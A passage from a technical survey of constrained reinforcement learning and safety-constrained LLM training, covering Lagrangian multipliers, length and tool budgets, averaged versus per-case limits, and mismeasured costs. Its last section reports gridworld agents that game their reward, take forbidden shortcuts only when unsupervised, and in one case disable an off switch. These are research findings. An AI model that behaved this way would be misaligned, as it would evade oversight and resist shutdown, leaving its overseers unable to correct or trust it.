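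The method relies on the single best policy that a KL penalty creates. For each $\lambda$, that policy is the original model with its responses reweighted by $e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$, and its expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises. Calibration therefore takes four steps:

1. Sample several responses from the original model for each of a small set of prompts.
2. Score every response once with the reward and cost models.
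3. For a trial value of $\lambda$, reweight the scored responses and compute their average cost.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the average is above the limit and lower it if it is below, halving the range of possible values each time.

Nothing has to be trained, so there is no lag between the penalty and the policy's response, and hence no overshoot.

The paper presents the result as exact for Best-of-N, but the delivery agent is a counterexample. Calibration gives $\lambda \approx 1.27$ for the reweighted policy, but with Best-of-N, any $\lambda$ above 1 selects a slow trip whenever the sample contains one. With $N = 2$, the agent goes fast a quarter of the time, which happens to be the correct rate. With $N = 4$, it goes fast one time in sixteen and uses only a quarter of its allowance. Real responses have many different scores, so the mismatch should be smaller, but operators still need to measure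 the cost at the value of $N$ they use.

The calibration error also has a bound, but it is too loose to help choose a sample size. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, $\beta = 1$, and the search covers multipliers up to 1, one term of the bound falls below 0.1 only with more than 200 million responses per prompt.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. With two models of about 3 billion parameters, average cost exceeded the limit when the multiplier was below the calibrated value and stayed within the limit when it was above. A larger multiplier than necessary made the answers less helpful. When separate reward and cost models scored the Llama model's answers, Safe RLHF had the best balance of reward and cost overall, and Best-of-N with the calibrated multiplier had the best balance among methods that left the model unchanged.

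Ratings from a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, differed little between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings rose and fell together. The small difference could also mean that the multiplier changed the cost score more than the actual harm.

Changing the limit in LARA takes little compute, but answering takes a lot because every reply requires $N$ drafts. A version that adjusts each token as the model writes avoids the extra drafts, but the researchers describe it as a heuristic without the same guarantee. The calibration prompts also have to resemble the prompts users will send. HC-RLHF, an earlier method with the same first author, requires high statistical confidence that the limit holds.

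### Limits on length

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and reinforcement learning tends to make that writing longer than necessary. Length is convenient to constrain because a program can count tokens exactly. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the average length of a response to $d$ tokens while rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

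In their first attempt, the cost was $(L - d)/d$ for a response of length $L$, and the model collapsed to extremely short answers. Any positive multiplier rewards every token saved, even in a response that is already short. They therefore charge only for length above the limit:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; \frac{L - d}{d}\right) .$$

The multiplier still responds to the average length $\bar{L}$ of all responses, including the short ones:

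$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\lambda + \eta \left(\frac{\bar{L}}{d} - 1\right),\; 0,\; \Lambda\right) .$$

The cap is $\Lambda = d/(L_{\max} - d)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response allowed in training. It keeps a correct answer from scoring below a wrong one just for being long. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct answer scores 1 if it has up to 2,000 tokens and 0.75 if it has 3,000, while a wrong answer within the limit scores 0.

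Because the policy and the multiplier use different costs, the method no longer solves the original problem exactly. The researchers prove that an idealised version loses at most $d/L_{\max}$ in reward. With these settings the limit is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of accuracy, so the practical case for the method depends on its measured results. The table shows these results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the length for the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

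| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 5,176 | 8,140 |
| Further training, no length term | 48.4% | 3,484 | 6,122 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 | 6,440 |
| Stepwise pruning (ThinkPrune) | 49.7% | 2,819 | 4,598 |
| LACONIC, limit 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 3,976 |

LACONIC cut answer length by 52% and lost less than one point of accuracy. Its lead over stepwise pruning is small. Further training with no length term also shortened the answers by a third, so the multiplier did not cause the whole reduction.

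In testing, the average response length was still 23% above the limit, and on the AIME it was nearly double the limit. Training had used a different mix of problems and cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens, while the test allowed 32,000. Training the multiplier fits the average limit to the training prompts, so harder prompts can push the average above it even if the model doesn't change. With a second model and a limit of 1,500 tokens, length fell by 71%, but accuracy on the AIME dropped from 30% to 24%.

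*Leash* (2025) begins with a limit on every response and replaces it with a limit on the average, for the same reason as Safe RLHF. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead minimises length while keeping performance above a threshold, which is better when a developer knows what accuracy a product needs but has no particular length in mind.

A single multiplier penalizes each token equally on easy and hard problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an alternative, the adaptive length penalty, which estimates a problem's difficulty from how often the model solves it and penalizes tokens more heavily on easy problems. This method sets no explicit length limit, so a developer can't tell in advance how long the answers will be.

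### Budgets for tools

Language model agents can also call tools, such as search engines and paid databases, and each call takes time or money. Stating a budget in the prompt is not enough to enforce it. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models made fewer calls when the stated price rose but systematically exceeded the budget.

For language model agents that use paid tools, the natural limit is a budget that applies to each task rather than to an average across tasks, because one user gains nothing when another user's agent spends less. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives zero reward to any attempt that goes over budget, however good the answer. It describes training directly on that reward as impractical, because an agent can phrase a tool call in too many ways to explore, and the available tools and their prices change from task to task. Its method instead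 plans at run time, using a learned model to predict what a call is likely to return.

Changing prices are also a problem for Lagrangian training, because a multiplier learned under one set of prices may be wrong under another. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a method that doesn't use a multiplier. The method tracks the remaining tool calls and tokens as part of the agent's state and updates them after every step, much like the running balance in Sauté RL, but the language model needs no further training. Software can count calls exactly, so it can also refuse any call beyond the budget. Getting the agent to use its calls where they help most is harder.

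## Limits met on average but broken in single cases

A multiplier usually enforces a limit only on an average, unlike software that refuses any tool call beyond the budget. The average may be over the policies produced in training, the prompts a language model receives, or the episodes a robot completes. Any of these averages can equal the limit while single policies, answers or episodes far exceed it.

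### Averages over training

The delivery agent described earlier, which switches after each update to the best route for the current $\lambda$, meets its limit of 1 only on average. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.45 and the step size is 0.1, two fast policies raise $\lambda$ to 1.05, then a slow one lowers it to 0.95. Training then repeats a cycle of four updates forever.

| $\lambda$ | Best policy | Return | Cost | Next $\lambda$ |
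|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Always fast | 10 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | Always slow | 6 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 1.15 | Always slow | 6 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 1.05 | Always slow | 6 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Average: 1.10 | | 7 | 1 | |

The average cost and return are exactly 1 and 7, and 7 is the most any feasible policy can earn. But training leaves the user with only one policy, and there is a one in four chance that it is the fast one.

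Storing the last four policies and drawing one at random before each trip works, but with neural networks this means storing several networks. A smaller step does not help, because even at 0.01, where $\lambda$ stays between 0.99 and 1.03, every fourth policy still always goes fast. Averaging the multiplier does not help either, because at $\lambda = 1.10$ the agent always goes slow and earns 6. Saving the best policy that meets the limit also gives an agent that always goes slow and earns 6.

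### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the Lagrangian's lowest upper bound on return equals the best return achievable within the limits (a zero duality gap). *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that a designer still can't simply find the right multiplier and train with it, because the theorem proves that two values are equal but doesn't provide a policy.

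Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. An agent can choose at random between two policies, so every point on the line between two achievable points is also achievable, which makes the achievable region convex. Policies with equal Lagrangians lie on a straight line of slope $\lambda$. The best policies for a given $\lambda$ are the points this line touches last as it slides upwards out of the region. Because the region is convex, some slope makes the line leave at the best feasible point, which is why there is no gap. But the line may touch the region along a whole edge. For the two routes, the edge runs from "always slow" to "always fast", and at $\lambda = 1$ the line lies along all of it.

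With finitely many states and actions, the top of the region is made up of straight edges, and its corners are policies that never randomise. A cost limit will nearly always fall partway along an edge. The best policy within the limit then has to randomise, and at the right multiplier it scores the same as the policies at both corners. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the solutions of the constrained problem are always among the best policies for the right multiplier. However, those best policies may also include others, some of which break the limit.

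In one example, an agent has to monitor two places, $R_1$ and $R_2$, from a base, $R_0$. From the base, it must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$. From either of those, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in $R_1$ and at least a third in $R_2$, and otherwise should be at the base as much as possible. Tossing a coin between the two available moves at every step solves the problem. The agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places, which is the most time at the base that the limits allow.

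Apart from a constant, the Lagrangian gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$. The agent only has to compare these three rewards.

| Multipliers | Best policy | Time in $R_0$, $R_1$, $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_2 < \lambda_1 < 1$ | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_1$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| $\lambda_1 > 1$ and $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ | Stay in $R_1$ | 0, 1, 0 |
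| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ | Any policy at all | Anything possible |

The right multipliers are 1 and 1, and they give the right value. Every step earns 1 and the two requirements subtract a third each, leaving 1/3, the share of time that the best feasible policy spends at the base. But because every step earns the same, all policies tie, and the multipliers give no guidance on which one to follow. Finding the right policy among them means solving the original problem.

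In some continuous problems, the agent does not need to randomise. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, consider environments in which no single state ever has a positive probability, as when random disturbances affect a robot's position. There, policies that never randomise can achieve every combination of return and cost that randomising policies can, and the duality gap is still zero. The agent can use the noise in the state instead of a coin toss. For example, a delivery agent could take the fast route whenever the wind speed at departure is in its lowest quarter. But ties remain, because at $\lambda = 1$ a rule that used the lowest half would score just as well. Rozada and colleagues break the ties by adding a small penalty on large actions and a small term in $\lambda^2$. They prove that the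 policy and multiplier then approach a solution of this slightly altered problem, assuming among other things that the altered value is concave in the action.

### Updating the multiplier in use

An agent with a memory could solve the monitoring problem without a coin, by visiting $R_0, R_1, R_1, R_0, R_2, R_2$ and starting again. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the multipliers as this memory. During training, they sample many values of the multipliers and train one policy that takes them as an extra input and maximises the penalised reward for each. In use, the multipliers start at zero, and after every block of steps the agent updates them:

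$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_i - \eta\,(\bar r_i - c_i)\bigr) ,$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the share of the block that the agent spent in place $i$ and $c_i$ is the required share. The multiplier grows while the agent neglects a place, until the policy sends it there.

With blocks of ten steps and $\eta = 0.5$, the policy in $R_1$ jumped between always leaving and always staying, while the agent spent exactly a third of its time there on average. Ordinary primal-dual training produced the same switching, but with a long delay. In one run, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only after about 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. The augmented policy switches immediately because it has already learned a response to every multiplier.

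Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the average reward falls short of the best by an amount proportional to $\eta$. The theorem assumes that:

- some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin;
- rewards are bounded;
- each block gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's average;
- the agent has a best policy for every multiplier it meets.

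The guarantee covers only the long run, so the agent can break the limit repeatedly at the start. If the delivery agent starts at $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, it makes four fast trips in a row before $\lambda$ passes 1. With $\eta = 0.01$, it makes 34. A smaller step size $\eta$ brings the reward closer to the best but lengthens this first run of violations, unless the operator starts $\lambda$ near its usual value.

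In a larger test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. This was not a hard test of the trade-off, since the requirements took up only half the agent's time and there was no other reward to pursue. The method also needs someone to keep measuring the constrained quantity after training, which is easy for time or energy but hard for the harm in a written answer.

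### Violations that cancel

Some agents have to learn on the job, where every episode of training counts. Theorists measure how well they do by regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short over $K$ episodes. For a cost limit there are two ways to add up the violations:

$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr) , \qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr) .$$

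In the weak version, an episode below the limit makes up for one above it. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation. Over 1,000 episodes of the four-policy cycle, the weak regret is zero and the strong regret is 750. The shortfall in return cancels out in the same way. The fast policy earns 3 more than the best feasible policy and each slow one earns 1 less, so the weak total is again zero and the strong total is 750.

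Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for problems with finitely many states and actions and unknown transition probabilities. For the two that plan with linear programs, they proved that strong regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average violation per episode shrinks to zero. For the two Lagrangian algorithms, they could prove this bound only for weak regret. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better, which matters because linear programs become impractical as the number of states grows.

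Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) gave a partial answer in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They used the augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic term breaks ties between policies, and proved a bound of $\sqrt{K}$ on strong regret. Their algorithm must start with a policy known to keep every cost below its limit, and with a lower bound on the margin. Their example is a racing car that stays well inside the track but may be arbitrarily slow. The agent first repeats this policy to learn about its environment, and halving the margin can quadruple the number of episodes this takes. Each later update also requires solving a harder problem than in an ordinary Lagrangian method.

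Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, removed the need for a known safe policy and kept the updates cheap. They added a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the policy's objective, with a weight $\tau$, and made the multiplier leak:

$$\lambda \leftarrow (1 - \eta\tau)\,\lambda + \eta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr) ,$$

with a floor at zero and a cap. The bonus leaves a single best policy for each $\lambda$, so a small change in $\lambda$ no longer flips the agent from one route to the other.

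The leak makes the cost settle slightly above the limit, because $J_c - d = \tau\lambda$ when $\lambda$ stops changing. With $\tau = 0.1$, the delivery agent settles at $\lambda \approx 1.02$ and goes fast 27.6% of the time, for a cost of 1.10. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the excess but makes the policy more sensitive to $\lambda$ again, so the steps have to be smaller too. A designer can also offset the excess by training with a slightly stricter limit.

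This was the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with a proven bound on strong regret that grows more slowly than $K$. The difference is small, since the bound grows as $K^{0.93}$. Halving the average violation that the bound allows takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a $\sqrt{K}$ bound. The proof still assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, and the theorem's step size depends on that policy's margin.

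In practice the algorithm did better than its bound. The researchers tested it on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, designed so that reward and constraint conflict. With settings chosen by experiment, its swings died down, while the ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit throughout the run. A larger step size made the ordinary algorithm's swings faster but no smaller. Stooke and colleagues, by contrast, found that a faster multiplier shrinks the swings. The results probably differ because the policy and the multiplier share one step size here, so raising it speeds up both and leaves their balance unchanged.

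A bound on strong regret caps how many episodes can use a policy that is far over the cost limit. If the strong regret is at most 100, for example, at most 100 episodes can have used a policy whose expected cost was 1 or more above the limit. The bound cannot rule out violations altogether, since an agent in an unknown environment may have to try an action to find out that it is unsafe. Strong regret is also computed from each policy's expected cost, so it can miss single episodes that go over the limit. A delivery agent that goes fast a quarter of the time has a strong regret of zero, although a quarter of its trips cost 4.

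### Convergence of the last policy in language models

A company that trains a language model deploys the final version, so it needs last-iterate convergence, in which the latest policy, and not just the average of all policies so far, approaches the solution. The KL penalty ensures that each multiplier has a single best policy, but training may still fail to find it.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a model that has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0. The model may give the first response at most 30% of the time. The original model is already exactly at that limit, so the best policy is to leave it unchanged. With a weak KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ and large steps, ordinary primal-dual training still failed to settle. Each multiplier has a single best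 policy, but a small change in the multiplier changes that policy sharply. The share of first responses is 30% at the correct multiplier of 1, 76% at 0.9 and 5% at 1.1.

Their remedy is optimism, which here means updating with a prediction of the next gradient. In the experiments, the multiplier's update replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with

$$2 g_t - g_{t-1} ,$$

which assumes that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time. The simplest case shows why this works. Suppose one player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$ while the other changes $y$ to lower it, so that the solution is $x = y = 0$. With steps of 0.1, each plain update moves the pair about 0.5% further from the solution, and after 100 updates the distance has grown by 64%. When both players extrapolate, each update moves the pair about 0.5% closer, and after 100 updates the distance has shrunk by 40%.

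The extrapolated updates add up to the running sum of past gradients plus the latest gradient, so they form a proportional-integral rule with equal gains. Li and colleagues apply this rule to the logarithm of $\lambda$.

They prove that the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. The result assumes bounded rewards, a strictly feasible policy, an original model that gives every possible response a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, and updates that can choose any probability distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove only that training comes within a distance of the solution that depends on the errors in each update and on $p_{\min}$, which is tiny for real models. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens, so $p_{\min}$ must be below $10^{-450}$.

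The practical evidence comes from experiments on Alpaca-7B, the model used for Safe RLHF, with that project's reward and cost models. Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version met the limit, and the ordinary version ended with worse safety scores. This is good evidence that the optimistic version works with large steps, but it doesn't show how much optimism helps when the steps are well tuned. The limit is also an average over prompts and responses, so even a model that has fully converged to the right policy may give some very harmful answers.

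### Averages over prompts

Suppose a model answers two prompts, and a cost model scores the answers at −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation.

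A limit on average cost can hide a complete failure on harmful prompts. If the limit is zero, a model whose answers cost 5 on every harmful prompt and −10 on every harmless one meets it as long as no more than two-thirds of the prompts are harmful. Adding harmless prompts to the training set lowers the average without changing any answer. The penalty can also reward the wrong changes, because lowering the cost of a safe answer from −10 to −15 reduces the average by as much as lowering the cost of an unsafe one from 5 to 0, and may be easier.

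To test whether this happens in training, Peng and colleagues selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. They then trained it with the method from Safe RLHF, which limits only the average. The model did not become safer, because it had met the limit from the start. Across their experiments with different starting costs, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe after training with this method. The researchers picked the prompts to produce the problem, so the experiment shows how compensation works but not how common it is.

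Their own method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(0, C)$, so safe answers count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R - \lambda \max(0,\, C)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) ,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_0$ the original model. In the example, the average rectified cost is 2.5 instead of −2.5. It can be zero only if every answer is safe. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a cap. It never falls, as with any limit of zero on a cost that cannot be negative.

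Peng and colleagues could not just set the negative cost advantages in PPO to zero, because an advantage compares an answer with the model's usual behaviour. An unsafe answer can have a negative cost advantage if the model's usual answers are worse. They therefore use the cost model to sort each batch into safe and unsafe answers. For safe answers, the training objective is the reward alone. For unsafe answers, it is the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, all divided by $1 + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 9$, the helpfulness of an unsafe answer has a tenth of its normal weight.

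The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on human preferences, first for helpfulness and then for safety. The middle columns use the cost model. In the last column, GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, most of them written to test safety.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
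| | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.3 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.5 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.1 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought the Llama model's average cost almost 7 below the limit, but the same cost model still classified 23% of the answers as unsafe. RePO reduced that share to 8.5%, and on Alpaca-7B from 9.4% to 3.9%. Average reward rose slightly with RePO and fell with Safe RLHF, so RePO's gains in safety did not come from making the models less helpful.

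The cost model that scored these answers was also used in training, so GPT-4's ratings are better evidence. GPT-4 also ranked RePO first by a wide margin, but on Alpaca-7B it ranked SACPO above Safe RLHF, the reverse of the cost model's order. It rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe.

Part of RePO's gain over Safe RLHF could come from its training settings, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of rectification alone. On the Llama model, they trained RePO with a learning rate two and a half times that of Safe RLHF. They also scaled RePO's reward term down to a twentieth of its size, an adjustment they do not report for Safe RLHF.

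RePO does not guarantee that every answer is safe either. With a finite $\lambda$ and a KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every response the original model might produce, including the unsafe ones. But even when the average rectified cost is above zero, it is more informative than the plain average. If it is 0.1, at most 10% of answers can have a cost of 1 or more, while a plain average of −12 sets no such bound.

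### Averages over episodes

In robot tasks, too, the average cost can hide a few bad episodes among many good ones, because it does not show how many episodes involved a violation. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) therefore also reports the share of episodes with no cost. It counts the return from any episode with a cost as zero, so an agent gets no credit for success in an episode where it did something unsafe.

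The agents trained on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. The limit was zero for all the standard algorithms. The table gives the average cost per episode, followed by the share of episodes without a violation. In the last two tasks, robots run or swim under a speed limit.

| Task | SB-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 0.3, 99% | 18, 81% | 22, 86% | 1.0, 99% |
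| Point, push | 8.0, 79% | 9.3, 78% | 27, 59% | 5.8, 77% |
| Car, push | 14, 71% | 6.3, 89% | 34, 65% | 4.2, 93% |
| Point, goals | 18, 68% | 17, 79% | 42, 47% | 9.3, 86% |
| Car, goals | 18, 66% | 16, 75% | 54, 45% | 13, 82% |
| Hopper | 0.0, 100% | 2.1, 60% | 2.9, 58% | 0.0, 100% |
| Swimmer | 0.9, 98% | 6.3, 33% | 6.5, 57% | 0.0, 99% |

TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 6.3 both when the Car pushed a box and when the Swimmer swam, but 89% of the Car's episodes were free of violations and only 33% of the Swimmer's were. The Car's unsafe episodes had an average cost of about 57, compared with about 9 for the Swimmer's. Both agents' overall averages are well below the customary limit of 25. So is the average for SB-TRPO with the Point robot on the goal task, although about a third of its episodes included a violation. Average cost and the share of episodes without a violation can also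 rank methods differently. On the circle task, PPO-Lagrangian had a higher average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian but more episodes without a violation.

CPO's recovery steps ignore reward, and with a limit of zero, CPO may take them for most of training. To address this, SB-TRPO, the researchers' own method, calculates the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires only a fixed share of it, 75% in these experiments.

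Suppose the best step for reducing cost lowers it by 2, while the best step for reward raises cost by 1. If SB-TRPO has to reduce cost by 1.5, it mixes the two steps with weights of 5/6 on the cost step and 1/6 on the reward step. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in finite problems with exact updates, cost falls to the lowest achievable level and return rises to the best possible at that level. The practical version estimates its gradients from a batch and has no such guarantee.

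On the four push and goal tasks, CPO usually had more episodes without a violation than SB-TRPO, but its return was negative on all four. It avoided violations partly by not doing the task. SB-TRPO had a positive return on all seven tasks. Although it is designed for zero violations, it still had at least one violation in 21% to 34% of episodes on the push and goal tasks, and the researchers recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

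They also retrained the standard algorithms with a limit of 15 on average cost. On the easier tasks, the agents used up this allowance and became much less safe, without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety fell.

### When an average is the right standard

A limit on the average still suits harm that adds up, such as electricity use or wear on a fleet of vehicles, provided that less harm in one case offsets more in another and there are enough cases for the average to be reliable. If the delivery agent goes fast a quarter of the time, a single trip has a cost of either 0 or 4, but the total for 1,000 independent trips will usually be within about 110 of 1,000, so an operator concerned only with the total has no reason to demand a stricter kind of limit.

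Energy use may need a different limit depending on whether the concern is the electricity bill or the battery. A limit on average use suits the bill, which depends on the total. But a robot that stops halfway gains nothing from the charge left over in another robot, so a limit on each mission suits the battery better. Wagner and colleagues nevertheless name battery use as a case for an expected-cost limit, with the example of a robot that must finish its mission before the battery is empty.

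Wagner and colleagues argue that zero is the only meaningful limit for harms that nothing can offset, but in their results no method reached zero on the harder tasks. Anyone who deploys such an agent accepts some rate of violations, whatever limit they used in training. A limit on the share of unsafe episodes would at least make that rate explicit.

If training takes place in simulation, violations harm nobody, and only the deployed policy has to meet the limit. If the agent learns while working, only the total over all episodes may matter for energy use, and weak regret is then an adequate measure. Weak regret is a poor measure for collisions, because an overcautious trip does not repair the damage from an earlier crash.

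Language models need limits on the average and limits on each answer. An average over prompts is reasonable for answer length, because the operator pays for the total number of tokens and short answers can offset long ones. It is a poor standard for dangerous instructions, because a very cautious answer to one user does not help the people harmed by an answer to another.

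## Costs that fail to measure the harm

Even a limit that holds in every single case restricts only the number that the designer chose to measure. A language model can meet a strict limit on each answer and still give dangerous instructions, if the cost model scores those instructions as safe. The measured cost and the harm can come apart in four ways:

- The cost omits a harm altogether.
- The penalty applies only under some conditions, such as when somebody is watching.
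- A network learned the cost from human judgments and makes errors.
- Circumstances change after training, and behaviour that used to be safe no longer is.

The multiplier cannot correct any of these problems, because it responds only to the measured cost.

### Harms that the cost leaves out

A limit on the measured cost can increase a harm that the cost leaves out. Suppose the delivery agent's slow route runs past houses at night, and each trip on it causes unmeasured noise with a harm of 6. Without a limit, the agent always takes the fast route, and the total harm is 4 per trip. With a limit of 1 on the measured cost, it takes the slow route three-quarters of the time. On average, the measured harm falls to 1 per trip, but the noise adds 4.5, so the total rises to 5.5.

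*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments from DeepMind, provides the simplest demonstrations of such gaps. The agent moves around a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In most environments it loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. It learns from this visible reward, but the researchers judge it by a second score that it never receives, called the performance function. The two scores differ in five environments.

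| Environment | Visible reward | Hidden performance | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the way | Reaching the goal quickly | Also subtracts 5 or 10 if the box ends up where it cannot be moved back | Both ignored whether the move was reversible |
| Boat race | 3 points for each arrow tile entered clockwise | Net progress around the track | Both went back and forth over a tile |
| Tomato watering | Number of plants that look watered | Number of plants that are watered | Both used a bucket that made every plant look watered |
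| Supervisor | Subtracts 30 for a forbidden tile, but only if the supervisor is present | Always subtracts the 30 | Both took the forbidden shortcut when unsupervised |
| Off switch | Reaching the goal, with a 50% chance of being switched off on the way | Counts only episodes without a shutdown | One disabled the switch |

The agents were A2C and Rainbow, two standard algorithms of the time. Each trained for a million steps with 20 seeds, and the researchers dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow did not tamper with the off switch, as theory predicted, but only after a small change to its code.

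Leike and colleagues expected these failures, since neither algorithm can learn from a score it never receives. The results therefore show what agents learn from a faulty signal, but don't measure how often designers write one. A cost for trapping the box would fix the first environment. But the researchers consider listing every such side effect laborious and brittle, and a designer who forgot the box when writing the reward could just as easily forget it when writing the cost.

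In another environment, a robot that must not get wet crosses an island and receives its distance from the water as a side constraint. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, because neither algorithm could use the constraint. Later work on constrained methods has made good progress on getting agents to use a correct signal like this one, but it does not help with the environments in the table, where the signal is wrong.

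### Penalties that apply only under supervision

In the supervisor environment, the supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can tell when. Replacing the penalty of 30 with a cost limit would not stop the agent from crossing the forbidden tile when unsupervised. Suppose crossing the tile costs 1 when the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, and the limit is zero. An agent that takes the long way when supervised and the shortcut when unsupervised has a measured cost of zero, even though it crosses the tile in half of all episodes. Raising $\lambda$ would not change this, because the unsupervised cost it multiplies is zero.

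The problem arises because the agent can tell whether the supervisor is present. If it could not, crossing the tile would carry an average penalty of 15, and the agent would avoid the tile whenever the detour took fewer than 15 extra steps. With a cost limit, the designer would also have to halve the limit, because the measured cost would be half the true cost. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason. They also suggest penalising any statistical dependence between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, but they tested neither idea.

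The problem has been compared to the diesel emissions scandal, in which some cars behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. More generally, penalising the signs of misconduct can teach an agent to conceal it.

### Errors in a learned cost

A cost model scores every answer under the same rules, so it avoids the gaps that come from supervising only some cases, but its scores are predictions and can be wrong. Dai and colleagues measured how often the cost models in Safe RLHF, which learn from harm rankings and safety labels, correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe. Accuracy was 95.62% for the first round's model, 84.54% for the second and 85.88% for the third. It dropped when researchers added prompts they had written to attack the language model, and these prompts probably made the answers harder to classify.

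The researchers also trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds, to compare the finished language models on one scale. It classified 85.83% of answers correctly. They did not use it to train the language models, so this figure is not the accuracy of the costs used in training.

Overall accuracy does not distinguish missed harms from false alarms. Suppose the error rate of about 14% applies equally to safe and harmful answers, and 200 of a language model's 10,000 answers are harmful. The cost model would detect 172 of them and miss 28. If training removed every detected case, the measured harm would be zero, but 28 of the remaining 9,828 answers, or about 0.3%, would still be harmful. The cost model would also flag about 1,390 of the 9,800 safe answers, so most of the penalty would fall on safe answers.

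Neither a stricter limit on the measured cost nor a statistical guarantee about that cost removes the 28. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents HC-RLHF, which builds on Safe RLHF and adds such a guarantee. HC-RLHF still uses a trained cost model to measure harm, so the guarantee is only as useful as the model's scores.

### How optimisation enlarges the errors

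The 28 missed answers would be a small problem if their share stayed at 0.3%. But training also favors answers with higher reward, and a full answer to a dangerous question often scores higher for helpfulness than a refusal. Once training has removed the detected answers, the missed ones may be among the highest-reward answers left.

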